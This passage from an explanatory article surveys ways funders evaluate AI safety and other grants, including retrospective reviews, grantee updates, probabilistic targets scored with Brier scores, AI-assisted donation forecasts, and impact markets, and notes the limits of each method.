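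A critic picked out a much less successful grant from the same fund. *Review of past grants* describes $100,000 that the fund approved in July 2022 for a video game about the problem of getting an AI system to accept being switched off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game. The fund manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early ventures fail. We can't tell how often the fund's grants failed from one failure chosen for criticism, but paying in stages might have saved some of the money. Another manager said the fund would probably do that for a similar grant in future.

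Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed some of the fund's other decisions. In early 2022, Linchuan Zhang had recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. By June 2023 the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he had become less sure that the grant was worthwhile, because money for such projects had become scarce and the $200,000 could have done more good elsewhere.

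### Asking the grantees

Scott Alexander also helped Manifold get started, with $20,000 from a grant programme run through his blog. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects progress reports on Manifold and 72 other projects, most of them outside AI. At least 17 recipients sent no new update, although some of the requests for updates had gone to spam folders.

Some results are easy to check. One team showed that cheap filters can remove the ozone that far-UVC lamps produce, which is a concern when disinfecting occupied rooms. Advocacy results are harder to interpret. Alexander was most impressed by his advocacy grants, particularly one to Good Ancestors, which he credits with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But he worried that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful.

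He also tried to value the whole programme, which had cost about $3 million. Companies that started with its grants were worth around $50 million. An investor at that stage might own 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the projects were companies, so if the other projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million.

Astral Codex Ten presents this as a sanity check, not a real estimate. One company accounts for much of the $50 million, and a high share price doesn't measure how well a charity has done. The same calculation would value a portfolio of AI safety grants at zero if none of its recipients sold anything.

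### Phone calls or written targets?

A funder can also follow a grant while the work is under way. In 2018, Open Philanthropy replaced detailed reviews with calls every six months and asked staff to sort what they heard into three categories: updates, lessons and impact. Davis defines an update as something that changes how much the funder expects from a grant, a lesson as something that changes how it gives in general, and impact as a milestone that has probably made the world better or worse. A new paper from an AI lab would usually be only an update.

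Clear examples of any of the three were rare, particularly in field-building and policy, which include many AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy planned to publish mainly results that were unusually clear or large. This saves time, but the public record will then make grants look easier to judge than they are.

The adviser who questioned a grantee's 20 policy recommendations proposed a stricter system in 2026. Before the donor pays the grant, donor and grantee agree in writing on a few targets, and the grantee estimates the chance of reaching each one. They score the targets once a year and include the failures in the report. A target should be a change in the world, such as a bill passing, rather than an activity, such as 50 meetings with lawmakers. A climate group that tried the system estimated a 65% chance that a bipartisan bill on permits would pass and a 20% chance that a bill on emissions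 would pass the House of Representatives.

The adviser cited a survey by Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, of 22 major donors who earn high salaries in order to give much of the money away. Thirteen could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. The group is small, but its members have a strong reason to find out. The adviser's firm sells this kind of monitoring, so he has a commercial interest.

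Suppose an AI policy group sets three targets for the year. The donor scores each target by subtracting the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated chance of success and squaring the difference.

| Target | Stated chance | Reached? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government agency cites the group's report | 80% | Yes | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
| A state bill uses the group's wording on incident reports | 50% | No | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
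| Congress passes a law requiring incident reports | 20% | No | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |

The average, called a Brier score, is 0.11. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. If the group had forecast 95%, 90% and 70% to impress the donor, it would have scored 0.43 for the same results.

Three targets are far too few to judge a grantee's honesty. A donor with 40 grantees, each with three targets, would have 120 and could check whether about half of those rated 50% succeeded. The donor would also need to look at the targets themselves, because a group can score almost perfectly by giving 95% to things that are bound to happen.

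This partly answers Open Philanthropy's objection that tracking single grants teaches little when most of them are long shots. A donor learns almost nothing when a grantee misses a target it gave a 20% chance of meeting, but if grantees met only two of 50 such targets, that would suggest they exaggerate their chances. Written targets would also let a donor compare grantees' predictions with the ones that Open Philanthropy's staff already score.

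The adviser thought a grantee would need about half a day. Someone who had done this work inside a charity replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own targets. The adviser agreed that funders should share one set of targets. A grantee might then need only ten minutes to report whether it had met three targets, although choosing good ones would still take thought.

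### Forecasting what a donation would change

FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, used it in 2026 to compare 18 funding proposals. For each one, the tool estimated the chance of a public sign of success by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The difference between these estimates is meant to show the donation's effect. A simple forecast could mislead because a donor's decision to give is itself a sign that the project is promising.

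| Applicant | Sign of success | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries outside the US back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two results | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Transluce | Two leading labs or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
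| Tarbell | Two government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |
| Forethought | Two official documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

Funding raises ControlAI's forecast chance of success the most in total, but it raises AI Safety Camp's over six times as much per dollar. This doesn't show that the camp is a better choice, because the signs of success differ in importance and difficulty. The forecasts are more useful for deciding how much to give one applicant than for choosing between applicants. For example, ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its chance by 15 percentage points, and the remaining $750,000 adds only 16.

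The tool read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and had to rely on public evidence, and nobody contacted the applicants. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* explains that many leading labs and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but this use does not count because the test requires them to acknowledge it in an official document. A donor who followed these forecasts would therefore favour publicly cited work over work that is used privately.

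Nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028, and even then only in part. If ControlAI gets its $1 million and reaches 250 signatures, that will be weak evidence for the 70% figure. The result can't be used to test the 39% figure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money.

### Paying for results afterwards

A funder can wait and pay for work that has already turned out well, which avoids having to predict success. Suppose a researcher needs $100,000, and an investor provides it in return for half of any later prize. Two years later, a large funder judges the work to be worth $500,000 and pays that amount, so the investor receives $250,000. If the work fails, the investor loses the $100,000. Supporters call this an impact market. They argue that people who are good at spotting useful projects early would make money and could then back more of them.

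Manifund was founded largely to create impact markets. *What happened to impact markets* reports that the team built its first website in less than two weeks but then had to wait six months for grantees to finish their work. Manifund moved on to giving regrantors budgets, and concluded that small trials of impact markets were not worth the complication. It now thinks some founders should set up ordinary companies, which can sell shares to early supporters and later win prizes.

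Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates a hypothetical return on early donations to Timaeus, a research group. Regrantors on Manifund's platform gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023, out of $599,700 raised that year. Timaeus later became part of Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

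This return depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. At 5%, the multiple falls to 13. At 20%, it falls to 36 if we leave out the $52 million that Resolution will receive only under certain conditions. Manifund also has an interest in showing that its regrantors choose well.

Later funding is useful evidence that a grantee persuaded a larger donor, but it doesn't show that the grantee reduced risk. If Coefficient is wrong about Resolution, the regrantors would still appear to have chosen well by this measure. A prize has a similar weakness, because the funder who awards it must still decide what the work achieved. The Timaeus founder's statement that the first grant let the group start months earlier is better evidence that the grant mattered.

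### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Research-year model | Which assumptions make one programme look better than another | Whether those assumptions are true, or what policy work is worth |
| Expert comparison | Large differences in opinion about the same grants | Whether a shared opinion is correct |
| Tracking people and publications | Visible work and changes of career | Private work, or what people would have done without the programme |
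| Grantees' own reports | Problems and results that outsiders would miss | Failures that grantees leave out |
| Check-in calls | Changes of plan while there is time to respond | Small effects spread over many grants |
| Targets with probabilities | Overconfidence, once a donor has scored enough targets | Whether reaching a target made anyone safer |
| Donation forecasts | Where extra money might change a visible result | The result under the funding level that did not happen |
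| Prizes and later funding | Early supporters whose choices impressed a later funder | Mistakes that the later funder shares |
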